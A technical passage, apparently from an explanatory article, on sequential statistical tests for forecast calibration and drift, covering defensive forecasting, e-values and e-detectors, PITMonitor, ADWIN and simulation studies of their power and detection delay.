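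One simple method uses only its past forecasts and whether it rained. For each probability on a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% up to 100%, it keeps a tally of the number of wet days after that forecast minus the number expected. Suppose the tally is +3 at 40%, because it has rained too often after that forecast, and −1 at 50%, because it has rained too seldom. The method then forecasts 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the tally at 40% but improve the one at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The weights make the expected gains and losses nearly cancel in either case, so the tallies grow too slowly to matter in the long run.

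Foster and Vohra's algorithm reduces calibration error slowly. If the total error is the sum of the sizes of the tallies, the algorithm keeps it to the order of T^(2/3) after T forecasts, so reducing the average error per forecast to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many forecasts. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Improved bounds for calibration via stronger sign preservation games* that no method can guarantee a total below the order of T^0.543.

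In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to other tests. Suppose a test of fixed length has at least a 95% chance of passing anyone who states the true probabilities. Sandroni showed that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature would choose the weather, they could win at least 95% of the time by stating the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that some random strategy wins at least 95% of the time without that knowledge. An e-value monitor with an alpha of 5% that runs for a planned number of days is a test of this kind.

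### How to deny a bettor any gain

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer found a strategy against betting tests that is simpler and doesn't need random forecasts. In *Defensive forecasting*, the bettor announces a rule each day before the forecaster states a probability. The rule gives the bet for every probability the forecaster might state, and it must be continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the bet.

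Suppose the bettor's records show that it rains 45% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 60% of the time after a forecast of 70%. The bettor draws a straight line through these two points to get an alternative probability q for any forecast p:

q = 0.3375 + 0.375p

The yes-or-no e-value then gives these factors:

| Stated probability | Bettor's alternative | Factor if it rains | Factor if it stays dry |
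|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 54% | 54% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 1.33 |

A forecaster who knows the bettor's rule says 54%. The bettor's alternative is then also 54%, so the bettor has nothing to bet on and the evidence does not change. The bettor may change the rule the next day, and the forecaster then solves for q = p again.

A continuous rule always has such a point, because the alternative can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0% or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the line must meet q = p somewhere. The theorem of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer also covers rules that always bet on rain, where the forecaster says 100%, and rules that always bet against rain, where the forecaster says 0%. In every case the bettor's capital never grows, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 never raises an alarm.

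A betting rule with a jump may have no such point. For example, the bettor might take q to be 10 percentage points above the forecast when it is below 50%, and 10 points below it otherwise. The forecaster can respond by choosing between 49.9% and 50% at random. The bettor's expected gain is then about 0.02% a day, whatever the weather. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) presents the continuous and random strategies as versions of one method, and also covers events with more than two outcomes.

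In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon put related game theory to practical use by adjusting the forecasts of existing models. The adjusted forecasts are guaranteed to be calibrated even if the data shift or the forecasts influence the outcomes. When a system adjusted this way passes a calibration test, the result mainly confirms that the adjustment works.

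### What a passed test can still prove

Passing a known calibration test therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events. The 54% in the example came entirely from the bettor's records. If the bettor's rule also used air pressure, the forecaster would have to vary the forecast with air pressure to pass. A more demanding test thus forces the forecasts to contain more information, but that information comes from the test.

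One response is to measure how well the forecasts separate different days. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates between rain and dry days. They use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). It is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement score, which is the average variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast. Lower values are better for all three:

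| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day fails a calibration test, but has a much better Brier score than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%, because its forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast removes the calibration error from the Brier score in the long run, whatever the weather. There is no similar automatic fix for poor refinement, which is a failure to separate wet days from dry ones.

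A Brier score still needs a comparison. If rain were as unpredictable as a coin toss, nobody could reliably score better than 0.25, so 0.25 would be the best possible score there even though it could reflect ignorance in a more predictable climate. A team can compare the forecaster with a rival on the same days, using a sequential test such as Henzi and Ziegel's. The forecaster must not see the rival's forecasts before making its own, because Marx and colleagues' method can use several rivals' forecasts as inputs and nearly match the best of them in the long run.

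The team can also keep its test secret. *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that defensive forecasting requires the bettor to reveal the strategy, at least one day at a time. A monitor that runs public software on data the forecaster can see in effect reveals its strategy. Choosing secretly from a public list of continuous tests doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat the average of their evidence as a single bettor and keep that average from growing. If every test starts at 1 and stops with an alarm when it reaches 20, at most one in twenty can ever raise an alarm. The secret test therefore has to use something the forecaster can't anticipate, such as a measurement it never sees.

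A validation set provides some of this protection automatically, because the forecaster has to commit to every forecast before the tester reveals any outcomes. All the strategies above need to learn the outcome of one forecast before making the next. Someone who knows the overall frequency of rain can still pass by forecasting that frequency every day, so the tester also needs to measure refinement.

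## Detecting a forecaster that was calibrated and then drifts

A forecaster may be calibrated for years and then drift, for example after a sensor change or at the start of a recession. A monitor that has multiplied e-values together since the first day reacts slowly to such a change, because their product shrinks while the forecaster is calibrated.

Take the monitor for 90% intervals again, with factors of 8/9 for a hit and 2 for a miss. While the true coverage is 90%, the average change in the logarithm of the evidence per forecast is

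0.9 × ln(8/9) + 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ −0.037

After 1,000 calibrated forecasts, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth has fallen by about 37, so the initial $1 has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. If coverage then drops to 80%, the logarithm rises by 0.044 per forecast. Reaching the $20 threshold requires a rise of 37 to recover the loss and another 3.0 beyond that, which takes roughly 890 forecasts. If coverage had been 80% from the first day, 68 forecasts would have been enough.

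The detection delay, which is the number of observations between the onset of miscalibration and the alarm, grows here by about 83 for every 100 calibrated forecasts before the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of rank-based monitors can also grow in proportion to the number of observations before the change, even if the monitors spread their capital over several alternatives.

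Smaller bets lose capital more slowly. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated a cautious bettor on data that never drifted, and the logarithm of its capital fell at about a ninth of the interval monitor's rate. Its median capital after a million steps was still only 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Standard double-precision floating point can't represent a number that small, so software should store the logarithm instead.

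A monitor that estimates its alternative from past outcomes also loses little, but it adapts slowly. If the forecaster drifts after 1,000 calibrated forecasts, the next 100 make up only 9% of the data, so the estimate barely reflects the drift.

### Holding money back for later bets

The team could reset the evidence to 1 every month, but each reset would bring a new false alarm risk of up to 5%. A gambler can avoid this by dividing the original $1 among many starting days. The stake is 1/2 on day 1, 1/6 on day 2, 1/12 on day 3 and, in general, 1/(t(t+1)) on day t, and these stakes add up to $1. Each stake starts its own running product on its day, and money not yet staked can't lose value.

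The evidence is the total of all the products in play. If e is today's factor and w is today's new stake, the update is simple:

new evidence = e × (old evidence + w)

The total plus the money still held back is a weighted average of test martingales. By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 20 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

If coverage drops after 1,000 calibrated forecasts, the stake that enters on day 1,001 is about one millionth of a dollar, so it has to grow 20-million-fold to reach $20. The natural logarithm of 20 million is 16.8. At an average log growth of 0.0444 per forecast, this takes about 380 forecasts, less than half the delay of the single product.

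Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use stakes that shrink more slowly, so day 1,001 receives about 1/48,000 of a dollar and the delay falls to about 310 forecasts. Day 1 then receives 24 cents instead of 50, so the delay for a fault present from the start rises from about 83 forecasts to 100. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that if a detector limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm, its delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the change. For late changes, their stakes achieve the slowest possible growth, while stakes of 1/(t(t+1)) make the delay grow twice as fast.

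### Adding a new dollar every day

The delay stops growing if the gambler adds a full $1 every day. The update becomes

new evidence = e × (old evidence + 1)

The restarted sum starts at zero, and two hits followed by a miss take it to 0.89, 1.68 and then 5.36. This sum is an e-detector. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) introduced the term for a non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps up to that time, if nothing has changed.

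The restarted sum can't use a threshold of 20, because the gambler pays in $20 within 20 days. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 instead. If the forecaster is calibrated, every bet is fair, so on average the gambler holds what they have paid in. They hold at least $1,000 at the alarm, so on average they have paid in at least $1,000, which takes at least 1,000 days. The average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm, is therefore at least 1,000 forecasts. In this example it is roughly 1,250, because the sum usually overshoots the threshold.

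When coverage drops to 80%, the next dollar has to grow 1,000-fold. That takes 6.9/0.0444, or about 155 forecasts, no matter how long the forecaster was calibrated. (Allowing for overshoot, the average is at most 171.) The table gives approximate delays, without overshoot, for changes at different times:

| Calibrated forecasts before the change | Single product, threshold 20 | Mixture over start times, threshold 20 | Restarted sum, threshold 1,000 |
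|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 83 | 155 |
| 100 | 150 | 166 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 380 | 155 |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 480 | 155 |

The single product is the fastest of the three at detecting a fault that is there from the beginning, and it is still faster than the mixture when the fault starts after 100 calibrated forecasts.

The last two columns are somewhat pessimistic because they include the contribution of only one of the stakes. Even if every interval before the change was a hit, the restarted sum would settle at 8 instead of falling towards zero. Starting from 8 saves about 50 forecasts, and the mixture gains a similar advantage after running for a few weeks.

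A team that also worries about intervals that are too wide, with 98% coverage, should run a separate restarted sum for each alternative and average the two. Keeping both bets in one account and dividing each new dollar in the account's current proportions can delay detection. During 1,000 calibrated forecasts, the 98% bet shrinks more than twice as fast as the 80% bet, so almost none of the new money goes to it. If coverage then rose to 98%, an alarm would take roughly 450 forecasts, compared with 150 for the average of separate sums. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas identify this weakness in earlier methods that restart the capital without restarting the division between bets.

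### Choosing between the two guarantees

The mixture has at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, so its average run length is infinite. The restarted sum is certain to raise one eventually, and a threshold of 1,000 only guarantees that the average wait is at least 1,000 forecasts, or about 2.7 years if forecasts are daily.

A long average run length doesn't rule out frequent early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm on day 1 half of the time, and on day 2,000 otherwise, has an average run length of about 1,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this, because their probability of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, the limit is 5% for the first 50 forecasts and 36.5% for the first year of daily forecasts. He also proves the converse,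 that any alarm rule that keeps this limit for every stopping time, as well as for every fixed date, is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

False alarm times still vary widely, which makes it hard to plan staff time around them. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues with a threshold of one million, false alarms came after 1.125 million steps on average, but half came before 0.78 million and a quarter before 0.32 million.

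The lifetime guarantee suits users who respond to an alarm with something expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a diagnostic model from a group of hospitals. In return, they accept a detection delay that grows with the forecaster's age.

A guarantee on average run length suits a team that can investigate an alarm in an afternoon and restart the monitor. For example, a weather service might monitor daily forecasts at 100 stations, each with a threshold of 1,000. It can expect at most about one false alarm every ten days in the long run, and it will usually detect a drop to 80% coverage within about five months. Xu's rule for detecting changes in a mortgage model gives the same kind of guarantee, with a mean time to a false alarm of at least 20 months.

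Many teams replace their forecaster on a schedule, and they can use Ramdas's inequality for an option between the two. To keep the probability of a false alarm over 365 daily forecasts to at most 5%, they set the threshold for the restarted sum at 365/0.05, or 7,300. The detection delay rises only to about 200 forecasts. Using this threshold is the same as dividing $1 equally among the 365 starting days and using a threshold of 20.

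### How PITMonitor works

So far, the null hypothesis has been that the forecaster is calibrated. PITMonitor, which Farran proposed in March 2026, tests whether the distribution of the PIT values stays the same over time, whatever its shape. It processes each outcome in five steps:

1. Calculate the outcome's PIT value.
2. Rank it among all the PIT values so far. If the values are independent and their distribution is stable, the newest value is equally likely to take any rank.
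3. Convert the rank into a conformal p-value. Subtract 1 from the rank, add a random number between 0 and 1, and divide by the number of PIT values. If the 200th value ranks 190th and the random number is 0.4, the p-value is 189.4/200 = 0.947. Under the null hypothesis these p-values are independent and uniform, so both unusually many high values and unusually many low ones are evidence of a change.
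4. Bet with a histogram of the earlier p-values, in the same way as for ensemble ranks. With 20 bins and 199 earlier p-values, plus one artificial p-value per bin, the total count is 219. If the new p-value falls in a bin with a count of 18, the e-value is 20 × 18/219 = 1.64.
5. Update the evidence with the mixture over start times described above, using stakes of 1/(t(t+1)), and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α. Then add the new p-value to the histogram for the next bet.

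With ranking, the team doesn't need to know the starting distribution. The first PIT values serve as the reference for later ones, so it can start monitoring without first collecting a clean baseline sample.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened. For each earlier time, it takes the p-values that followed and calculates a Bayes factor, which is their probability under a histogram of unknown shape divided by their probability under a flat one. The estimate is the time with the largest Bayes factor. The team can use it to decide which past forecasts to re-examine, since the alarm may come long after the change. If the drift grows in stages, however, the estimate tends to fall in the strongest stage rather than at the onset.

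### What a PITMonitor alarm means

PITMonitor is not designed to detect constant miscalibration, because its null hypothesis is stability. If 90% intervals have covered 80% of outcomes since the first day, the PIT histogram is uneven but its shape never changes. The ranks therefore remain uniform, and PITMonitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm.

An alarm can also mean that calibration has improved. If engineers correct a biased deployed forecaster, its PIT distribution changes and PITMonitor may raise an alarm, as it would for a new fault. Farran recommends inspecting the PIT histogram after an alarm to find the direction of the change. A team that wants to detect both constant faults and changes can run PITMonitor alongside a calibration test, each with an alpha of 2.5%.

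The signal of a change also fades as new PIT values join the reference sample. Suppose coverage drops from 90% to 80% after 1,000 forecasts, with the extra misses split equally between the two tails. Then 20% of new PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% of the earlier values. After 1,000 more forecasts, 15% of the reference sample lies in these tails, and after 9,000 more, 19% does. The difference that PITMonitor relies on has shrunk from ten percentage points to one, although the forecaster's calibration has not improved.

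The histogram also adapts slowly during the same period. With 20 bins, a histogram that matched the new PIT pattern would multiply the evidence by 2 for an outcome in either outer bin and by 8/9 for any other, as the interval monitor does. After 1,000 stable forecasts and 100 from the new pattern, the actual factors are only about 1.09 and 0.99. PITMonitor must therefore gather evidence from weak bets before the signal disappears. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically.

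Very early changes are hard to detect for a more basic reason. If coverage drops to 80% after ten forecasts, the stream differs from one with constant 80% coverage only in its first ten outcomes, and a test of stability must avoid raising an alarm on the constant stream. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a formal version of this argument: no detector that limits lifetime false alarms for every possible distribution can be guaranteed to detect every change at a fixed early time, however long it runs. A calibration test avoids this problem because it compares PIT values with the uniform distribution, which is known in advance.

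PITMonitor's guarantee also depends on independent PIT values. A forecaster whose temperature predictions are too high every summer and too low every winter breaks this assumption, so an alarm may reflect only this seasonal pattern.

### Conformal test martingales and ADWIN

PITMonitor is one of the conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues use to decide when to retrain a model. These tests can use any numerical score calculated from each case, such as the prediction error. They convert the ranks of the scores into p-values and bet against those p-values being uniform. Their null hypothesis is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally likely. Independent cases from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable.

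The choice of score determines what an alarm means. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then ran the test on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. With a random forest, a standard prediction method, and a threshold of 100, the median delays after the switch to red wine were:

| Score | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest wine in the training data | 29 |
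| Prediction error, with its sign | 70 |
| PIT value | 199 |
| Size of the prediction error | 222 |

The score that detected the change fastest doesn't use the quality ratings, so it shows only that the wines are different. A robust model might handle that change without losing accuracy or calibration. The PIT score was slower here, but it is the only one of the four that measures where outcomes fall within the forecast distribution.

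When the test used the signed error, a restarted sum with a threshold of one million detected the drift after a median of 64 wines, slightly sooner than the single product with a threshold of 100. Conformal tests also lose their signal as new cases join the reference sample. In one run that used the size of the error, the evidence stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

Sliding-window detectors discard old data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced a popular one called ADWIN. It keeps a window of recent values and, after each new value, checks whether it can split the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it reports a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to choose its length.

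*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out that ADWIN can monitor any numerical series. However, ADWIN detects only changes in the average. If it monitors raw PIT values, it will miss intervals that become too narrow on both sides, because the average PIT stays at 0.5. Monitoring hits and misses, or Valentin's folded PIT values, would reveal this narrowing.

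If the average is constant, ADWIN's chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most a chosen value, such as 0.1%. Farran objects that these chances accumulate over a stream, so the per-step limit gives no lifetime guarantee. It does still limit early false alarms. At 0.1% per step, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 steps is at most 5%, the same limit as for a restarted sum with a threshold of 1,000. However, the per-step limit guarantees an average run length of only about 500 steps.

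The methods therefore support different conclusions:

| Method | What an alarm is evidence of | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test with a mixture over start times | The forecaster has not been calibrated at every step | Lifetime probability |
| Calibration test with a restarted sum | The same | Average run length |
| PITMonitor | The PIT distribution has changed, for better or worse | Lifetime probability |
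| Conformal test martingale | The chosen score's distribution has changed | Lifetime probability, or average run length if restarted |
| ADWIN | The average of the monitored series has changed | Probability at each step |

Suppose a stormy month makes temperatures harder to predict, and the forecaster widens its intervals by the right amount. The errors grow, so ADWIN or a conformal test that monitors their size may correctly report a change. The PIT values remain uniform, so an alarm from PITMonitor or the calibration tests would be false. If the forecaster had kept its intervals at their usual width, more PIT values would have fallen near 0 and 1, and all of these methods could have detected the change.

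## What simulations show about power and delay

In a simulation, the researcher sets the forecaster's error and therefore knows which alarms are correct. The researcher can then measure power and delay for monitors that have to estimate their alternative from the data, as most real ones do.

### An error that is there from the start

Arnold and colleagues drew outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They built 121 forecasters that predicted normal distributions, with errors in the mean and the spread that each ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Each run had 360 forecasts and used an alpha of 5%. They estimated rejection rates from 5,000 runs. The e-value tests could reject at any step, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran once, at the end.

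When monitoring stopped the first time the e-value crossed 20, the e-values had about as much power as the fixed test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, and the e-values were better at detecting errors in spread. When only the final e-value counted, the e-values had less power than the fixed tests, because in some runs the e-value had crossed 20 and then fallen back below it.

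The split between bias and spread follows from what each test measures. With 360 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects only if the largest gap in the PIT distribution exceeds about 7.2 percentage points, whereas an e-value responds to the whole shape of the distribution. The table compares two faults, assuming an ideal bet that uses the true distribution:

| Fault | Largest gap in the PIT distribution | Forecasts for an ideal bet to reach 20 |
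|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.3 standard deviations | 11.9 points | 67 |
| Stated standard deviation 30% too small | 8.5 points | 18 |

Bias pushes all the PIT values in one direction, which produces one large gap in the middle. Intervals that are too narrow push some values down and others up, which splits the gap between the two sides. Valentin's folded PIT would combine the two halves into one gap of 17 points. A fixed test on folded values would therefore have been a stronger baseline for comparison with the e-values on spread errors.

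The results for other kinds of forecast were also mixed. For ensembles of 20 members, the beta-binomial e-values were more sensitive than the usual chi-squared rank test, which has to allow for every possible pattern across 21 ranks. For one-sided claims, such as the flood agency's, a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did better overall than the e-values, although their smooth version came close when the forecasts were overconfident.

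E-processes therefore have similar power to a general-purpose test, but a test built for one particular fault is much harder to match. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups of pupils whose true means differed by about 0.2 standard deviations. Looking for bias in a forecaster's standardised errors is a very similar problem. A fixed test planned for 200 pupils per group had 52% power, while an e-process had detected the difference in 21% of studies by that point. At 400 per group, the figures were about 81% and 48%. By 1,000 per group, the e-process had reached 92%.

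In the same simulation, with no true difference, the e-processes gave false positives in about 2% of studies and the single fixed test in 5.1%. The e-processes therefore lost some power by not using their full allowance for false alarms. Part of it went unused because Ville's inequality covers monitoring that runs forever, while these studies stopped at 1,000 pupils per group. According to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, existing anytime-valid methods usually need close to double the sample to match a planned test's power.

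### Planned looks against open-ended monitoring

Two simulations from 2026 test calibration itself with repeated looks at the data. Both use the calibration slope, the factor by which a model's stated log-odds must be multiplied to give the true ones. The correct slope is 1. If the slope is 0.8 and the overall level is right, a stated probability of 10% corresponds to a true probability of about 15%, and a stated 90% corresponds to about 85%.

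*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* ran its updatable hospital statistic 2,000 times. Testing once kept the false alarm rate close to 5% after both 10,000 and 100,000 patients, even when the monitored patients had a different mix of risks from the reference group. A single test after 2,000 patients detected a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs. Testing ten times at the 5% level raised the false alarm rate to 21%, close to the roughly 19% that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated for normally distributed data. Ten planned tests at the 0.5% level lowered it to 3.0%. This Bonferroni correction was stricter than necessary, but a hospital with ten scheduled reviews could use it without needing e-values.

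Xu compared planned and open-ended methods more directly, by the width of the interval that each gives for the slope. The simulated lender had 4,000 loans and expected 150 borrowers a month to repay early. The true slope was 0.875, and each method ran on the same 500 simulated histories. These are the median widths:

| Method | After 36 monthly looks | After 240 monthly looks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni for 36 looks, large-sample approximation | 0.092 | Not valid |
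| Bonferroni for 36 looks, guaranteed bound | 0.110 | Not valid |
| Confidence sequence | 0.105 | 0.044 |
| Open-ended spending, alpha/(t(t+1)) at look t | 0.135 | 0.061 |

The confidence sequence is built from e-values and allows monitoring to continue indefinitely. After 36 months, its interval was about 14% wider than the narrowest planned interval, so matching that width would take roughly 30% more data. It was slightly narrower than the planned interval with a guaranteed bound. For open-ended monitoring, the confidence sequence also does much better than dividing alpha among infinitely many looks. All four methods were conservative, since their intervals contained the true slope at every look in at least 98% of the histories.

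Xu also simulated a team that fits the slope to each month's loans separately and computes an ordinary 95% interval each time. Over 36 months, all the intervals contained the true slope in only about 15% of histories, close to the 16% expected from 36 independent intervals (0.95 to the power of 36 is 0.16). In the other 85%, the team would have wrongly concluded at least once that the slope had moved.

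The wait depends more on the volume of data than on the choice between these methods. With a true slope of 0.90, the median time until the whole confidence sequence lay below 1 was 26 months for a book of 2,000 loans, 13 months for 5,000, 4 months for 20,000 and 2 months for 50,000. These medians include only the runs that reached that point within five years.

### PITMonitor and ADWIN on the same streams

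None of these simulated errors began partway through a stream. Farran tested that case with a neural network that forecasts a normal distribution for each outcome. The network was well calibrated before the drift. It then processed 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it, in three scenarios:

- **Abrupt:** the relationship between all the inputs and the outcome changes at once.
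- **Gradual:** old and new relationships mix for 500 observations before the new one takes over.
- **Local and expanding:** the change affects only part of the input space and spreads in three steps.

PITMonitor ran with an alpha of 5%. Its competitors were the seven drift detectors in River, an open-source library for streaming data. The table gives the results for PITMonitor, ADWIN and HDDM_A, the next best of the seven, with mean delays in observations:

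| | PITMonitor | ADWIN | HDDM_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms before the drift | 3.8% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Delay, abrupt | 77 | 27 | 60 |
| Delay, gradual | 189 | 27 | 168 |
| Delay, local and expanding | 1,919 | 115 | 2,032 |
| Detection rate, abrupt and gradual | 96.2% | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| Detection rate, local and expanding | 96.2% | 99.1% | 52.5% |

On these streams, ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table. But for both methods, the detection rate and the false alarm rate add up to exactly 100% in every scenario, so the benchmark appears to count a stream as missed if the detector had already raised a false alarm on it. Both methods found the drift on every stream without an early alarm, so the difference in detection rates (96.2% versus 99.1%) doesn't measure sensitivity.

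The same counting rule explains some results that look absurd. The Page–Hinkley detector has a detection rate of only 0.4% because it had already raised a false alarm on 99.6% of the streams before the drift began. HDDM_A's rate of 52.5% does show a real weakness at detecting drift, since false alarms account for only 6 of the 47.5 percentage points by which it falls short of 100%.

Farran ran all seven competitors at their default settings. Four of them raised false alarms on at least 90% of streams, which reflects those defaults on this kind of data more than the methods themselves. A team would normally adjust a detector that behaved like this before relying on it. The comparison with ADWIN is more informative because ADWIN did well without any tuning.

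ADWIN's false alarm rate of 0.9% applies to 2,500 stable observations. If false alarms kept arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one would pass 5% after about 14,000 stable observations and reach 30% after 100,000. For PITMonitor, that chance can never exceed 5%, however long it runs. A team that makes 50 forecasts a week would need more than five years to reach 14,000 observations, and might reasonably prefer ADWIN because it is faster. A website that makes a million forecasts a day would reach 14,000 within half an hour.

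The abrupt drift was also very large. In River, ADWIN checks for a change only every 32 observations by default, and its first check after the onset comes at the 28th observation. Its delay of 27 is therefore probably the shortest possible in both the gradual and abrupt scenarios. To raise an alarm within 77 observations, PITMonitor's evidence must have grown by roughly 20% or more per observation, whereas the interval monitor's evidence grows by about 4.5% per forecast when coverage drops from 90% to 80%. Both methods would take much longer to detect smaller drifts, which are also harder to notice by other means.

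The local scenario is closer to that harder case, and there PITMonitor took 1,919 observations on average to raise an alarm. If the three steps divide the 2,500 observations evenly, the last step comes about 1,670 observations after the onset, so on average the alarm came only after the drift had reached its full extent. PITMonitor's estimate of when the change began was off by 1,839 observations on average, compared with 1.2 in the abrupt scenario and 6.8 in the gradual one.

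### A robot that drifts off course

Valentin tested an e-value monitor on a simulated robot that moves around a flat area and measures its distance to beacons at known positions. A particle filter estimates the robot's position and represents the uncertainty with 500 weighted points. The robot also drifts steadily, but the filter's motion model omits this drift.

A cloud of points in two dimensions has no PIT value, so the monitor reduces the problem to one dimension. At each step it draws a random direction and projects the cloud and the robot's true position onto it. It then checks whether the true position lies inside the central 90% of the projected points, and multiplies the evidence by the factor for a hit or a miss, as in the temperature example. The monitor chooses the direction without using the data, so a calibrated filter should get hits 90% of the time in any direction.

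There were 20 runs of 500 steps at each of three drift levels:

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | None |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | About 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | About 143 |

Alarms became more frequent as the drift grew, but even at the highest level of drift the monitor missed the fault in 11 of 20 runs. This is partly because the projection direction is random, and a projection at right angles to the drift picks up little of it. Valentin notes that a projection along the worst direction would raise the alarm earlier if the team knew that direction. The median steps cover only the runs that raised an alarm, so the median of 330 comes from three runs.

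Twenty runs also give only a very rough estimate of the alarm rate. Three alarms in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%, and nine alarms with a rate from 23% to 68%.

The filter is still miscalibrated at the lowest drift level, so the absence of alarms there means that the monitor missed the faults. It can't confirm the promised false alarm rate, although Valentin treats it as agreeing with that rate. Checking the rate requires runs with no drift, and many more of them, because a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 5% would produce no alarms in 20 runs about 36% of the time.

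Such runs would be especially useful here because the guarantee may not hold for this robot. The guarantee requires a 90% chance of a hit at every step, given everything the monitor has recorded. The monitor records the robot's true position at earlier steps, but the filter receives only noisy distance measurements. If the true position was far outside the cloud a moment ago, it probably still is, even if the filter is working perfectly. Misses would then cluster and could cause a false alarm. The random directions weaken this effect, but only a simulation without drift could show by how much.

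### Speed against specificity

Xu ran a larger comparison of monitors for a slope that changes, with 400 simulated histories of 144 months in each setting. Simulation also set the thresholds, so that each monitor would raise an alarm in about 5% of histories when the slope stayed at 0.646, the lowest value Xu treats as acceptable. In the main test the slope began at 1 and fell over 12 months, starting in month 49. The table shows four of the eight monitors. The first is a restarted sum of e-values for the slope, and the second is a cumulative sum chart based on the model's scores:

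| Monitor | Slope falls to 0.55 | Slope falls to 0.85 | Only the overall level changes | Only the mix of loans changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted sum for the slope | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cumulative sum chart | 100% | 98.5% | 81% | 74% |
| Restarted sum for the level | 7% | 6% | 100% | 3% |
| E-detector based on a forecast score | 2% | 0% | 100% | 1% |

The cumulative sum chart took a median of 16 months to detect the fall to 0.55, while the e-value monitor for the slope took 45. The e-value monitor fell far short of Xu's preregistered goal, which was a delay at most half that of the best competitor.

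Much of the chart's speed comes from reacting to changes that the e-value monitor is designed to ignore. The chart also raised an alarm in nearly every history in which the slope stopped at 0.85, well within tolerance, and in 74% of those in which the model was as well calibrated as before and only the range of borrowers had changed. The e-value monitor could not respond to the decline until the slope passed 0.646, which takes about nine months if the decline is steady, and then had to distinguish 0.55 from 0.646. A lender that can investigate alarms with little effort may prefer the chart, but one that has to rebuild a model after each alarm would waste a lot of work with it.

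The last two rows are e-value methods as well, but they hardly ever detected the change in slope because they bet on other faults.

The simulated thresholds also show how conservative the general guarantees are. A restarted sum's probability of a false alarm within 144 months is at most 144 divided by its threshold, so guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires a threshold of 2,880. In Xu's simulation, a threshold of about 750 was enough. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) develops the idea of simulating thresholds into a general method. It keeps the e-process but sets the rejection boundary using reference paths generated under the null hypothesis. These paths are easy to generate for a test of PIT values, since a calibrated forecaster's next-day PIT values are independent uniform random numbers.

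### The drift is the researcher's choice

These rankings depend on the fault the researcher simulated. Farran's drifts change the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which increases the prediction errors as well as spoiling the calibration. This favors a detector that monitors errors. If a software update instead halved the forecaster's stated standard deviations but left its central forecasts alone, the errors would not change, and an ADWIN monitor on those errors would have nothing to detect. The PIT values, however, would pile up near 0 and 1. Farran considers sensitivity to this kind of fault PITMonitor's most distinctive property, but none of the three scenarios isolates it.

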